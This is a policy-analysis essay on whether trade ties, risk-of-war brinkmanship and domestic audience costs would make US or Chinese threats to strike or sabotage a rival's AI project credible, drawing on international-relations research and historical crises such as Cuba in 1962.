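Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) focuses on future trade rather than present trade. Leaders have a reason to keep the peace if they expect trade to continue, and more reason to start a crisis if they fear losing markets and raw materials. The review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* presents this as a way to settle the dispute between liberals, who think interdependence makes war too expensive, and realists, who think it makes states vulnerable and tempts them to seize what they need. One of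 Copeland's cases is Japan, which went to war with the United States in 1941 after losing access to American oil.

The convinced leader in the earlier table gained 35 by striking and lost 12. Suppose a strike would also end trade worth 3 a year to his country. If he expects that trade to last another ten years, his losses rise to 42, so he holds back. If he expects the rival to cut it off within a year anyway, his losses rise only to 15, and he still strikes.

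### Showing resolve without force

Gartzke and his co-authors think economic ties keep the peace mainly by giving states a way to prove they are serious. If B can break off trade before the bargaining starts, it will do so only if it is ready to fight, because it then expects to lose the trade anyway and gives up little by ending it early. When A sees B break off trade, it makes a better offer and nobody has to fight. This is the same reasoning as Fearon's sunk costs. Morrow also thinks more such signals make a peaceful settlement more likely.

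The first example is the Agadir crisis of 1911, when Germany sought compensation for French expansion in Morocco. Britain and France withdrew money from German banks, which endangered a gold standard that all three countries valued, and Germany gave way in November. The second is the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States sold pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to IMF reserves until it withdrew from Egypt. The sales hurt Britain far more than the United States, so Suez looks more like ordinary punishment than a costly signal.

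A government trying to stop a rival's AI project could use trade in this way, but only by giving up something it wanted to keep. Washington restricts chip sales partly to slow Chinese AI, so another chip restriction is weak evidence that it would order a strike. China would have more reason to take a ban on Chinese consumer goods seriously, because the ban would raise prices for American voters.

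### The statistical evidence

Most statistical studies compare pairs of countries year by year to see whether those with closer economic ties have fewer militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to war. The best-known dissent, *Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri, 1996), found that low to moderate trade was associated with fewer disputes but very close ties with more. It found no effect on wars, but its data included only 14 wars among 14,341 observations, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect. In reply, *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (Russett and Oneal, 1999) found that trade still reduced conflict in data from 1950 to 1992.

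| Study | Period | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barbieri | 1870–1938 | Very close trade ties make disputes more likely |
| Gartzke and colleagues | 1951–85 | A neighbouring pair's yearly chance of a new dispute falls from 1.05% to 0.28% if openness to foreign capital and foreign investment both rise by one standard deviation |
| Martin and colleagues | 1950–2000 | Thirty years of globalisation raised the chance of conflict by about 20% for countries within 1,000 km of each other |
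| Feng and colleagues | 1962–2014 | Doubling the trade between two countries cuts their chance of conflict by about 30% |

The second result comes from only about 2,100 of the nearly 21,000 observations, because figures for foreign investment were scarce. In the full sample, trade had no statistically significant effect.

*Make Trade not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2007) distinguishes trade with a potential enemy, which lowers the risk of war, from trade with other countries, which raises it by making that enemy easier to replace as a trading partner. For distant pairs of countries, which would include the United States and China, the paper finds that these two effects of globalisation almost cancelled out.

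A correlation between trade and peace may also arise because countries trade less when they expect to fight each other. *For better trade, give peace a chance* (2010) describes research by Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny, who concluded that peace leads to trade and not the reverse. In *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010), Hegre, Oneal and Russett responded to such studies by modelling both effects at once, and found that trade and conflict each reduce the other.

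*The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) probably has the best answer to this problem. From the 1960s, better aircraft made it much cheaper to send goods by air. This most helped pairs of countries whose air route was much shorter than their sea route, such as Lithuania and Iraq (less than 3,000 km by air and 14,000 km by sea). Germany and Norway already had a short sea route and gained little. Geography decided which pairs gained most, so if those pairs then fought less, trade is the likely cause. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the researchers co-wrote, adds that the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985 gave a similar result.

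A 30% cut from a doubling of trade would reduce a yearly risk of 1% to 0.7%. But the 30% figure is an average over many pairs of countries, most of them without nuclear weapons, and the typical dispute had much lower stakes than control of superintelligence would, so it would be a mistake to assume that each doubling of trade cuts the chance of an American or Chinese strike by 30%.

### The war of 1914

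The First World War is the usual counterexample to the idea that economic ties restrain countries from attacking each other. In the years before the war, foreign trade equaled 38% of Germany's national product and more than half of Britain's and France's. Russia did 45% of its trade with Germany in 1913, and the two countries went to war the next year.

Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, reply that we should look at all the European crises since 1871, not just the one that led to the First World War. Crises among Britain, France, Germany and Russia, which traded heavily with one another, generally ended peacefully. Crises among the less connected states of eastern Europe often led to war, and the fighting in 1914 began there, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Germany and Russia had promised to support these weaker allies, and so had largely left the decision to go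 to war to governments with less trade to lose.

Other scholars blame the First World War on German autocracy, or on leaders who misjudged how much damage a war would do. Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney note that Germany and Russia were raising tariffs against each other before the war, which fits Copeland's argument about expectations of future trade.

Gartzke and Lupu concede they cannot prove that trade kept the earlier peace. Even if they are right, Germany and Russia still chose to back their allies despite the trade at risk. In an AI crisis, Washington or Beijing would decide directly whether to strike, so the earlier crises between trading powers may be the better comparison, unless the two countries were already at war over Taiwan.

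### What Washington and Beijing would lose

The United States and China traded about $580 billion of goods in 2024, before a tariff war sharply reduced that trade in 2025. A few goods that are hard to replace matter more than the total as a restraint on attacking a rival's AI development.

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. JPMorgan Chase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that China also has a dominant position in many other minerals and chemicals that go into AI chips, and that Chinese manufacturers dominate production of transformers, switchgear, batteries and circuit boards for data centres. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, China could stop exporting the parts that American companies need to build their own.

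China's weakness is in making chips. It cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and relies on older foreign equipment. China and the United States both depend on Taiwan, the leader in advanced chip manufacturing and packaging. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its output, in the first year. China would lose nearly 17% of its output and the United States nearly 7%. These figures count toward W, the cost of a major war. A strike that did not lead to war would cost the attacker much less.

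Even a limited strike would hurt others besides the target. The backers of Stargate, a huge American data-centre venture, include SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi, so a Chinese missile strike on it could destroy Japanese and Emirati property. A damaged site might also serve foreign businesses, as Amazon's did in the Gulf. JPMorgan estimates that American firms spent about $490 billion on AI in 2025, and a few large American and Chinese AI companies make up a significant share of the world's stock-market value. An attack on either country's AI industry would therefore probably cause losses for investors in many countries, including the attacker's own.

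By striking, the United States would also put its allies' cooperation at risk. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea help it keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. If they thought the strike was reckless, they might stop helping, and China could then replace its losses faster.

But trade might not end completely. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* challenges the assumption that war severs trade, and points out that some goods take much longer than others to add to an enemy's military strength. After a strike, China might keep selling clothes to Americans while refusing to sell them rare earths. A leader who expected this would estimate his trade losses at well below the value of all trade with the rival.

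### Covert sabotage

Most of these costs depend on the target knowing who attacked it. If an export ban would cost the attacker 20 but the target had only a 10% chance of tracing the sabotage, the expected cost would be 2. Malware that quietly spoiled a training run might not alarm investors, because the developer could mistake the damage for a technical fault or keep the attack secret. Cutting the power to a data centre would harm its foreign customers even if the attacker were never identified.

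Economic ties therefore restrain missile strikes much more than sabotage, and may lead a worried leader to choose sabotage instead. Sabotage through exported equipment is an exception. If Americans discovered that China had tampered with the transformers it sold them, they might stop buying Chinese electrical equipment.

### Export controls and separate supply chains

The 2025 disputes between the United States and China show that trade can be both a restraint and a weapon. In April, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths. The same month, the United States restricted sales to China of the H20, an AI chip made by Nvidia, then allowed them again that summer. In October, China announced much broader controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened a further 100% tariff. By the end of the month, he and Xi Jinping had agreed to suspend the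 newest measures for a year.

In May 2026 JPMorgan said that both governments were observing an informal restraint, and that Washington had been reluctant to retaliate while it depended on Chinese materials. This fits the signalling theory fairly well, since each side showed that it could hurt the other and they settled without force. But neither side was deciding whether to launch a military strike, so the episode is only indirect evidence about that decision.

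It also gave both countries a reason to become less dependent. China's latest five-year plan prioritizes self-reliance in chips and computing power, while Congress has been considering tighter controls on chips, chip-making equipment and remote access to AI computing. CSIS accepts that a country may sensibly find other suppliers for a few vital goods, but warns that a general retreat from trade would, on average, make conflict more likely.

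In Copeland's terms, China has less reason to hold back if it expects to lose access to foreign chips whatever it does. American controls already keep it from buying the best chips made in Taiwan, so destroying the factories that make them would do more direct harm to American AI companies than to Chinese ones. China has also barred American AI models from its market, so American firms have less to lose from an attack on Chinese data centres.

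With less to lose, either country would find it easier to carry out a threat, and its rival would have more reason to believe it. That would strengthen deterrence under MAIM, but it would also make an attack more likely if deterrence failed. But the separation will take time. JPMorgan's analysts think a Chinese lithography company is at least ten years from competing with ASML, the Dutch market leader. If AGI arrives before then, China will probably still depend on foreign equipment when its leaders have to decide whether to strike.

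## Threats that work by raising the risk of an unintended war

The risk of a major war is a reason not to strike, but it also frightens the target. If a small attack on an AI project makes war slightly more likely, both countries share the danger, and the target may be able to end it by stopping the project. A leader who would never deliberately start a war over AI might still take a step that could lead to one, so a rival can believe a threat to take that step.

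### How the threat works

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the threat is not believable. If he instead starts rocking the boat, it might tip over even if he doesn't want it to, so the other has a reason to row.

Between states, the process has four steps:

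1. The threatener takes a limited hostile action, such as a blockade or a small attack.
2. The action makes a major war more likely through accidents, false alarms, panic or hasty decisions, which neither government fully controls.
3. Both governments live with that risk while the confrontation lasts, and either can raise it by going further.
4. The one less willing to bear the risk gives way, unless war breaks out first.

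A threat to risk war is easier to carry out than a threat of certain war. A government that threatens certain war and has misjudged its rival must either fight or back down. If it threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war, it can carry out the threat and still have a 95% chance of avoiding war. But the target has the same chance of avoiding war, so the threat frightens it less.

A government can't create this risk just by talking. As Schelling pointed out, it can't announce that it was 2% ready for war yesterday and is 7% ready today. Hinting that it "may or may not" retaliate doesn't help much either, because the target will expect it to choose peace when the time comes. The government has to do something that leaves even its own leaders unsure whether they can keep control. Schelling called this brinkmanship, and compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, rather than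 a cliff edge where a person can stand safely and decide whether to jump.

### How the risk adds up

Suppose a crisis has six steps and each carries a 5% chance of war. The total risk is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Leaders who would have refused a 26% risk at the start might still reach the sixth step, because at each step they decide only whether to accept another 5%. After three steps, the remaining three carry a risk of about 14%, and the danger the leaders have already survived no longer affects their choice.

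Those who survive such a crisis also learn less from it than they may think. Schelling compared it to surviving a single round of Russian roulette, which doesn't show that the game is safe.

### Powell's models

The political scientist Robert Powell modeled Schelling's idea using game theory, notably in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). In his models, two states take turns either giving way or raising the risk of disaster a little. The most risk each state will accept depends on its resolve.

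If the threatener would accept a 20% risk of war and the target only 10%, and both know this, the target gives way immediately and nobody runs any risk. A dangerous crisis requires uncertainty about how much risk the other side will accept. The target may keep going because it thinks the threatener will stop at 5%. The more resolved state can also lose, because the threatener may give up first if it wrongly believes the target would go to 30%.

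In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell added a choice about how much force to use. More force improves a state's chance of winning but makes nuclear war more likely. He found that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. A state that expected Beijing or Washington to go to almost any length to protect its AI project might therefore use malware instead of missiles, even though stopping such a determined developer would take a more damaging attack.

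Powell also found that when extra force raises the risk more sharply, intense fighting becomes less likely and low-level fighting more likely. If missile strikes on data centres seemed especially likely to start a nuclear war, the model would imply more sabotage.

A state can try to avoid this trade-off by finding an attack that works without much risk. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can coerce a nuclear-armed rival by threatening a limited conventional success. One condition is that the challenger has a way to achieve its military aim without escalating further than it wants. The equivalent for AI would be sabotage that reliably halted a project without killing anyone. MIRI doubts that this kind of attack is available.

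### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which could not remove the missiles that had already arrived. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) summarises the standard account, in which the blockade pressured the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, because American and Soviet ships might start shooting at each other.

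Several dangerous incidents were outside the two leaders' control, including three on 27 October:

- Soviet troops in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot.
- Another U-2 got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and American fighters with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect it.
- American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. It had a nuclear torpedo, and by some accounts its captain wanted to prepare it for firing before another officer calmed him down.

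American warning systems also gave false reports of missile launches during the crisis.

On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. He complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the lost U-2 for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, but Khrushchev made the larger public retreat.

The incidents may have mattered less than the theory suggests, although the sequence seems to follow the four steps above. Soviet records indicate that Khrushchev told colleagues on 25 October that he was willing to trade the missiles for a promise not to invade. The events of 27 October may have hurried him without changing his mind. Schelling defined brinkmanship as creating a "recognizable" risk, but American officials did not know about the submarine's torpedo, one of the worst dangers of the crisis,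 so it put no pressure on Kennedy.

Famous crises that ended peacefully are also a biased sample. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists the choice of cases and selection effects among the standard problems in this research. Leaders may never start the confrontations that frighten them most, so those confrontations don't appear in the record.

### Leaders who avoid the risk

Some historians and political scientists doubt that leaders manipulate the risk of war in the way Schelling described. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994) that Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared losing control and made concessions to escape the danger. Kennedy let a Soviet tanker through the blockade, and the first ship his navy boarded was a Lebanese freighter. He and his advisers had agreed to bomb an anti-aircraft site if a U-2 was shot down, but he held back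 when it happened. Khrushchev rebuked the commanders responsible and told them not to fire on any more American planes.

Kennedy accepted a great deal of danger to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, he put the odds of war between one in three and even. But he chose a blockade over an air strike partly because it was less likely to start a war. The crisis is good evidence that shared danger pushes leaders towards a settlement, but much weaker evidence that they will deliberately increase the danger to get better terms. A leader who ordered an attack on an AI project would probably do it to damage the project and see the added risk of war as a drawback.

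Powell raised a different objection in 1985. If leaders are rational and control their weapons, they can keep limited attacks limited, so only accidents and irrational decisions are left to chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that real leaders aren't rational enough for this argument to be reassuring. Even after an accident, someone has to decide to escalate, and a person who is angry, frightened or humiliated might do so. Pauly and McDermott identify three sources of risk: accidents, leaders losing control of themselves, and leaders losing control of other people. A target can fear all of these without believing that its rival would calmly choose a nuclear war.

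### A crisis over an AI project

A threatener pressuring a rival in this way might first break into a developer's systems, then carry out small disruptive attacks, and then damage the equipment the project needs.

| Step | Example | How it could get out of hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrusion | Hackers read engineers' messages and copy a model | The target finds them in a network that its military also uses and thinks they are preparing for war |
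| Small disruptive attacks | Malware makes AI chips fail more often | The malware spreads to hospitals or to other countries |
| Damage to power or chips | A cyberattack shuts down a power plant or a cooling system | People die, or a military base loses power during the crisis |

Malware has spread beyond its target before. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a program that erased data. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The attack didn't lead to a war between Russia and any of the other countries affected.

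Schelling used a simple game to study how fear of a surprise attack could start a war. Each state gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 0.5 and its victim loses 0.5. Both prefer peace. But if one state thinks it has a 60% chance of being attacked, holding back is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.1, and attacking is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so it attacks. In this game, a state does better by attacking whenever it puts that chance above 50%. An intrusion into a power grid could make a nervous government think an attack is more likely, even if the hackers only wanted to interrupt a training run.

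A frightened target might also rush its AI into use. It could put a poorly tested system in charge of defending its networks, or skip safety checks to finish before the next attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk of more than 10% of losing control of the technology if the alternative was falling behind. They contrast this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, which was three in a million. If sabotage made the target race harder, it would increase one of the dangers the threatener wanted to prevent. A government willing to run a risk of more than 10% of losing control of its AI may also be hard to sway with an extra 5% chance of war.

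Many of the people involved would not be under either government's command. Employees of an AI company might hack back, and criminals hired for sabotage might do more damage than their employers wanted.

### Whether cyber operations escalate

Cyberattacks seem to lead to fighting only rarely. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists*, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness (2014) found 110 cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. These involved only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals, and most did little damage. None started a war, though some accompanied the fighting between Russia and Georgia in 2008.

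This record can't rule out a small risk of war from each incident. If every incident had carried an independent 2.7% chance of starting a war, the chance that none of the 110 would do so was about one in twenty. An attack that crippled a project on which a government had staked its future would also be much more provocative than most of these incidents.

States sometimes use cyberattacks to avoid escalating. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an air strike, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead. A month earlier Israel had bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

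In surveys for *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against other attacks with comparable effects. Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Some teams had a cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable.

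Players who knew they were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Players with the cyber weapon posed the greater danger, because their confidence in it encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerability also led some players to let subordinates or machines make launch decisions. A government that was too sure its malware would work might likewise act more aggressively in an AI crisis, although these players were not deciding what to do about a rival's AI.

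Cyberattacks rarely escalate, which helps a leader who only wants to damage a rival's AI project. But this is a problem for a leader who wants the risk of war to frighten the rival into stopping, because the rival can look at the record of past attacks and conclude that the risk is small.

### Sabotage that the target doesn't notice

Covert sabotage has an even more basic weakness as a form of pressure, because the target can't be frightened by an attack it mistakes for a technical fault. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the results of training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which gives attackers cover and limits the diplomatic damage. That cover helps an attacker who only wants to slow the project, but it removes the shared risk of an unintended war.

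The target might also discover the sabotage without learning who was responsible. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. The target might then blame the wrong country, which would make war more likely, and the target would still not know what it had to do to make the attacks stop. To apply pressure, the threatener would have to give up deniability and let the target know, at least privately, who was attacking and why.

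*Superintelligence Strategy* advises states to tell each other in advance how they would escalate. This would make an accidental war less likely, but to the extent that it succeeded, it would also remove the uncertainty that this kind of threat depends on. The attacks would then have to deter through the damage they did.

### A risk that has to continue

Compellence requires continued pressure, which here comes from the risk of war. Schelling gave the example of a 1% risk of disaster for each week of defiance. The total risk grows quickly, and he said that such a threat makes sense only if the rival can comply soon enough to keep the total tolerable.

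| Time under a 1% weekly risk | Total chance of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| 6 weeks | 6% |
| 6 months | 23% |
| 1 year | 41% |
| 2 years | 65% |

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, makes time central to a formal model of war between nuclear powers. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, which leaves more time for an accident. If the defender's chance of winning the conventional fight is p, the chance that the war turns nuclear is

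n / (n + α / (p(1 − p)))

where n is the rate at which accidents lead to a nuclear exchange and α sets how quickly the fighting ends by conventional means. With made-up weekly values of 0.01 for n and 0.05 for α, an even contest lasts almost five weeks on average and has a 4.8% chance of turning nuclear. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, the war lasts less than two weeks and the chance falls to 1.8%.

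In this model, states have a reason to act decisively and finish quickly. A leader might conclude that he should destroy a rival's data centres in one large attack rather than spend a year sabotaging them. But the model doesn't include the possibility that a larger first strike is more likely to start a nuclear war, which Schram leaves for later research. It also assumes that neither side's survival is at stake, while a leader who feared superintelligence would believe that it was.

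A large attack might not end the contest either, because the developer could rebuild or move its work elsewhere. In Cuba, the United States could watch from aircraft as the Soviets dismantled the missile sites and shipped the missiles away, and Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November. A government that agreed to stop an AI project could restart it later with the same researchers and chips. If the threatener had to provoke a new crisis after each restart, and each crisis carried a 5% chance of war, six restarts would bring the total risk back to 26%. Inspections could let the threatener stop applying pressure sooner, but the target would have to admit the inspectors while still under attack or soon afterwards.

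## Public threats and the domestic cost of backing down

A leader who makes a public threat ties his hands, in Fearon's sense, if voters or colleagues would punish him for not acting. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. A leader can create one with a speech alone, without a blockade or other dangerous military move. But an audience cost makes a threat against an AI project believable only if people at home would punish the leader for not attacking and the rival government knows that.

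### How the penalty changes the decision

The sceptical leader in the strike inequality would gain 6 and lose 12 by attacking, so attacking leaves him 6 worse off than holding back. If he has publicly promised to attack, he keeps the promise only if he would lose more than 6 at home by breaking it. An audience cost of 8 would be enough.

A threat still gives the rival some information when the penalty for backing down is smaller. This leader puts the expected harm from the rival's project at 20, so he gains 20 if his threat stops it. If he loses nothing by breaking his word, he might as well threaten however slim the chance of success, and the rival learns nothing from the threat. If he loses 4, bluffing is worthwhile only when he thinks the threat has better than a one-in-six chance of working. A leader who already wants to attack isn't deterred by this penalty, since he expects to carry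 out his threat. The rival should therefore take the threat a little more seriously than one that carries no penalty, although a bluffing leader would also make it if he thought it likely enough to work.

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment, and in which audience costs grow as the public confrontation continues. Leaders who would rather back down than fight tend to do so early, so each side learns about the other by watching whether it stays in. Eventually a leader may have so much to lose at home that he prefers war to backing down. If both leaders reach that point before either has learned enough about the other, they fight, possibly over something that neither thought worth a war at the start.

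Fearon suggested that democracies can convey their intentions more credibly because their leaders face stronger domestic audiences. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, points out that this is an extra assumption added to Fearon's model. The model applies to any government whose leader would suffer for backing down, which could include China's.

### What survey respondents punish

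*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. Tomz gave a nationally representative sample of more than 1,000 American adults a story about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the president says that the United States will stay out, and it does. In the other, he threatens to push the invaders out and then does nothing. The invasion succeeds in both. About 49% of respondents disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, compared with 33% for the one who had said he would stay out.

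The penalty was larger if the president backed down after fighting had begun. But *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) notes that Tomz found no evidence that adding a show of force to a verbal threat, before any fighting, increased the penalty. Flying bombers near China might therefore frighten Chinese leaders without making American voters punish the president more for backing down.

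Tomz's comparison also doesn't separate respondents who dislike a president for breaking his word from those who dislike him for threatening war in the first place. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call disapproval of the threat itself a belligerence cost. They separated the two reactions by adding a scenario in which the president makes the threat and carries it out, and concluded that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about inconsistency. Hawkish respondents cared more about the inconsistency, while doves objected more to the threat.

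The distinction matters because a leader incurs the belligerence cost as soon as he makes the threat, whether or not he later attacks. Suppose the penalty of 8 consists of 5 for threatening and 3 for failing to follow through. The 5 is a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, so only the 3 gives the sceptical leader a reason to attack. Since attacking would leave him 6 worse off, he backs down.

A president can also reduce the penalty by explaining why he backed down. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that respondents were more forgiving if he said that new information had changed his mind. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, an experiment run during the 2016 presidential transition, found that Democrats and Republicans punished Donald Trump about equally for an empty threat. Both groups were more lenient if he said that backing down was in America's interest.

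There is also some doubt about what these surveys measure. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post by political scientists on the blog Duck of Minerva, argues that respondents dislike inconsistent politicians on any subject, so a short story about a president who breaks his word invites them to disapprove. If so, the 16 points may have little to do with foreign policy. Respondents also read only about the broken promise, while voters in an election year have other issues to consider.

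A threat against an AI project should come with a promise not to attack if the rival complies, but public opinion may do less to enforce that promise than to enforce the threat. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, found that Americans punished a president for abandoning a threat and also for joining a conflict after promising to stay out. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint reporting a 2021 repeat of the experiment, again found a penalty for abandoning a threat but none for abandoning a promise of restraint. If the newer result is right, an American president could bind himself to attack more easily than to leave a cooperative China alone.

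### What happens in real crises

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided clear commitments because they wanted to keep their options open. Voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than whether it matched an earlier speech, and the study found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs played a minor part in a few crises where the public was already hawkish, but in those crises anger about a broken promise is hard to distinguish from anger about a weak policy.

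A study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no twentieth-century crisis in which a leader used a threat to create a commitment he did not already have. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums almost always meant to fight anyway. Other leaders left themselves ways to back down, and a president who had threatened an AI project could use most of them.

| Way out | Example from Snyder and Borghard | What a president might say about a Chinese AI project |
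| --- | --- | --- |
| The threat did not cover this act | The missiles are not offensive ones | Human researchers still direct the work |
| The rival gave up something else | Germany accepted land in central Africa instead of Morocco | China has agreed to let inspectors into one site |
| A cheaper action fulfilled the threat | Boycotting the Olympics | New limits on chip sales are the response |
| Action will come later | A larger defence budget | The military's hackers will get more money |

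Kennedy's warnings before the Cuban missile crisis are perhaps the best example of a leader regretting a public commitment. In September 1962 he said that the United States would not tolerate offensive missiles in Cuba. When the missiles were discovered in October, he told his advisers that he should have said he didn't care about them. He thought that doing nothing after such a warning would increase the danger. But he was talking about the Soviet reaction at least as much as about American voters. The warning also came too late to deter Khrushchev, who was already shipping the missiles.

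The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied great-power crises that involved a democracy and ended without war, and reached a conclusion similar to Snyder and Borghard's. He argued that democratic leaders preferred to keep their options open, and that when they did commit themselves in public, their opponents paid little attention to the domestic consequences of backing down.

Slantchev replies that these two claims are hard to reconcile. Leaders have reason to avoid public commitments only if the commitments bind them, and in that case an opponent would almost certainly notice. He also finds audience costs in Trachtenberg's own cases. During the Fashoda crisis of 1898, a dispute between Britain and France over a fort in Sudan, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, took the matter public to reassure angry voters and could then make hardly any concessions. In the Agadir crisis of 1911, the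 German foreign minister deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling, and his government suffered serious political damage at home when it backed down.

Slantchev's logical point seems a little too strong. A leader can know that his voters would be angry while a foreign government misjudges them, especially if that government has never had to win an election. Agadir is also a mixed example. It shows that the penalty can be real, but the German government chose to suffer it rather than fight, so it evidently expected war to be worse.

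Case studies may be unable to settle the matter. *Still Looking for Audience Costs* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2012) observes that a leader who meant to use public anger in this way would be unlikely to write down the plan, since voters who learned of it might not cooperate. Selection is also a problem, because leaders will rarely risk a penalty large enough to be visible. This is why some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science, as *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) recounts.

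Gartzke and Lupu also doubt most of the statistical evidence that democracies do better in crises, partly because the usual data include many disputes where nobody made a threat. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser examined only cases with actual threats and found no sign that democracies' threats worked better.

Fearon's model also assumes that a threat does not make it harder for the target to give in, which is doubtful. Roseanne McManus's *Aggressive Rhetoric and Effective Coercion* discusses an experiment by Matthew Gottfried and Robert Trager in which aggressive foreign rhetoric made Americans more supportive of a successful war and less willing to accept under half of a disputed territory. If Chinese citizens react the same way, a public American ultimatum would make it politically harder for Xi Jinping to stop an AI project, as well as for the president to refrain from attacking it.

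### Chinese audiences

Chinese voters can't remove Xi, but other people might punish him for an empty threat. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that an autocrat faces audience costs if members of the elite have a reason to punish him and can coordinate to do it, and if foreigners can see this. In her statistical analysis of military disputes, democracies were no better at generating audience costs than most autocracies. The exceptions were mainly regimes in which one man controlled the people who might have removed him.

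China fitted the first group better when Weeks wrote than it does now. Xi has since abolished the two-term limit on the presidency and purged many senior generals. If his colleagues are too frightened to act against him, a public threat binds him less. Even if they could still punish him for backing down, American analysts may find that hard to tell from outside the Politburo, and a penalty they can't see does not make a Chinese threat more credible.

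Jessica Chen Weiss, who studies Chinese nationalism, identified street protests as a more visible signal. Anti-foreign protests are dangerous for the Communist Party because they can turn against it, and they are hard to break up. When the government allows them, it shows that it is willing to take that risk and makes it harder for itself to compromise. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, the authorities allowed large protests. In 2001, after a Chinese pilot died in a collision with an American spy plane, the authorities prevented protests, which Weiss interprets as a sign that they wanted a settlement.

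A missile strike that killed Chinese engineers could plausibly set off protests like those that followed the US bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999. Protests against an American training run are harder to imagine. Protests therefore seem more useful to China when it is the target of a threat than when it is making one.

Survey experiments in China suggest that its citizens respond to threats somewhat as Americans do. Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that respondents disapproved more of inaction after the government had explicitly threatened force. But vague threats that came to nothing increased approval, as did explanations that restraint now would bring success later. In an experiment by Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston, appeals to China's peaceful identity or to the economic costs of a conflict made a retreat easier to accept. These studies concerned territorial and maritime disputes,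 which, unlike AI projects, Chinese schools and media have taught people to care about for decades. The Party could also censor reports of a threat it no longer wanted to carry out.

Angry language from Beijing is weak evidence of what China would do. An explicit threat from Xi that named both the condition and the response would be stronger evidence than a hostile editorial in the Global Times.

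### Whether American voters would demand an attack

Americans are worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of adults said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and only 10% said the opposite. In a poll that year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, 64% said superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built.

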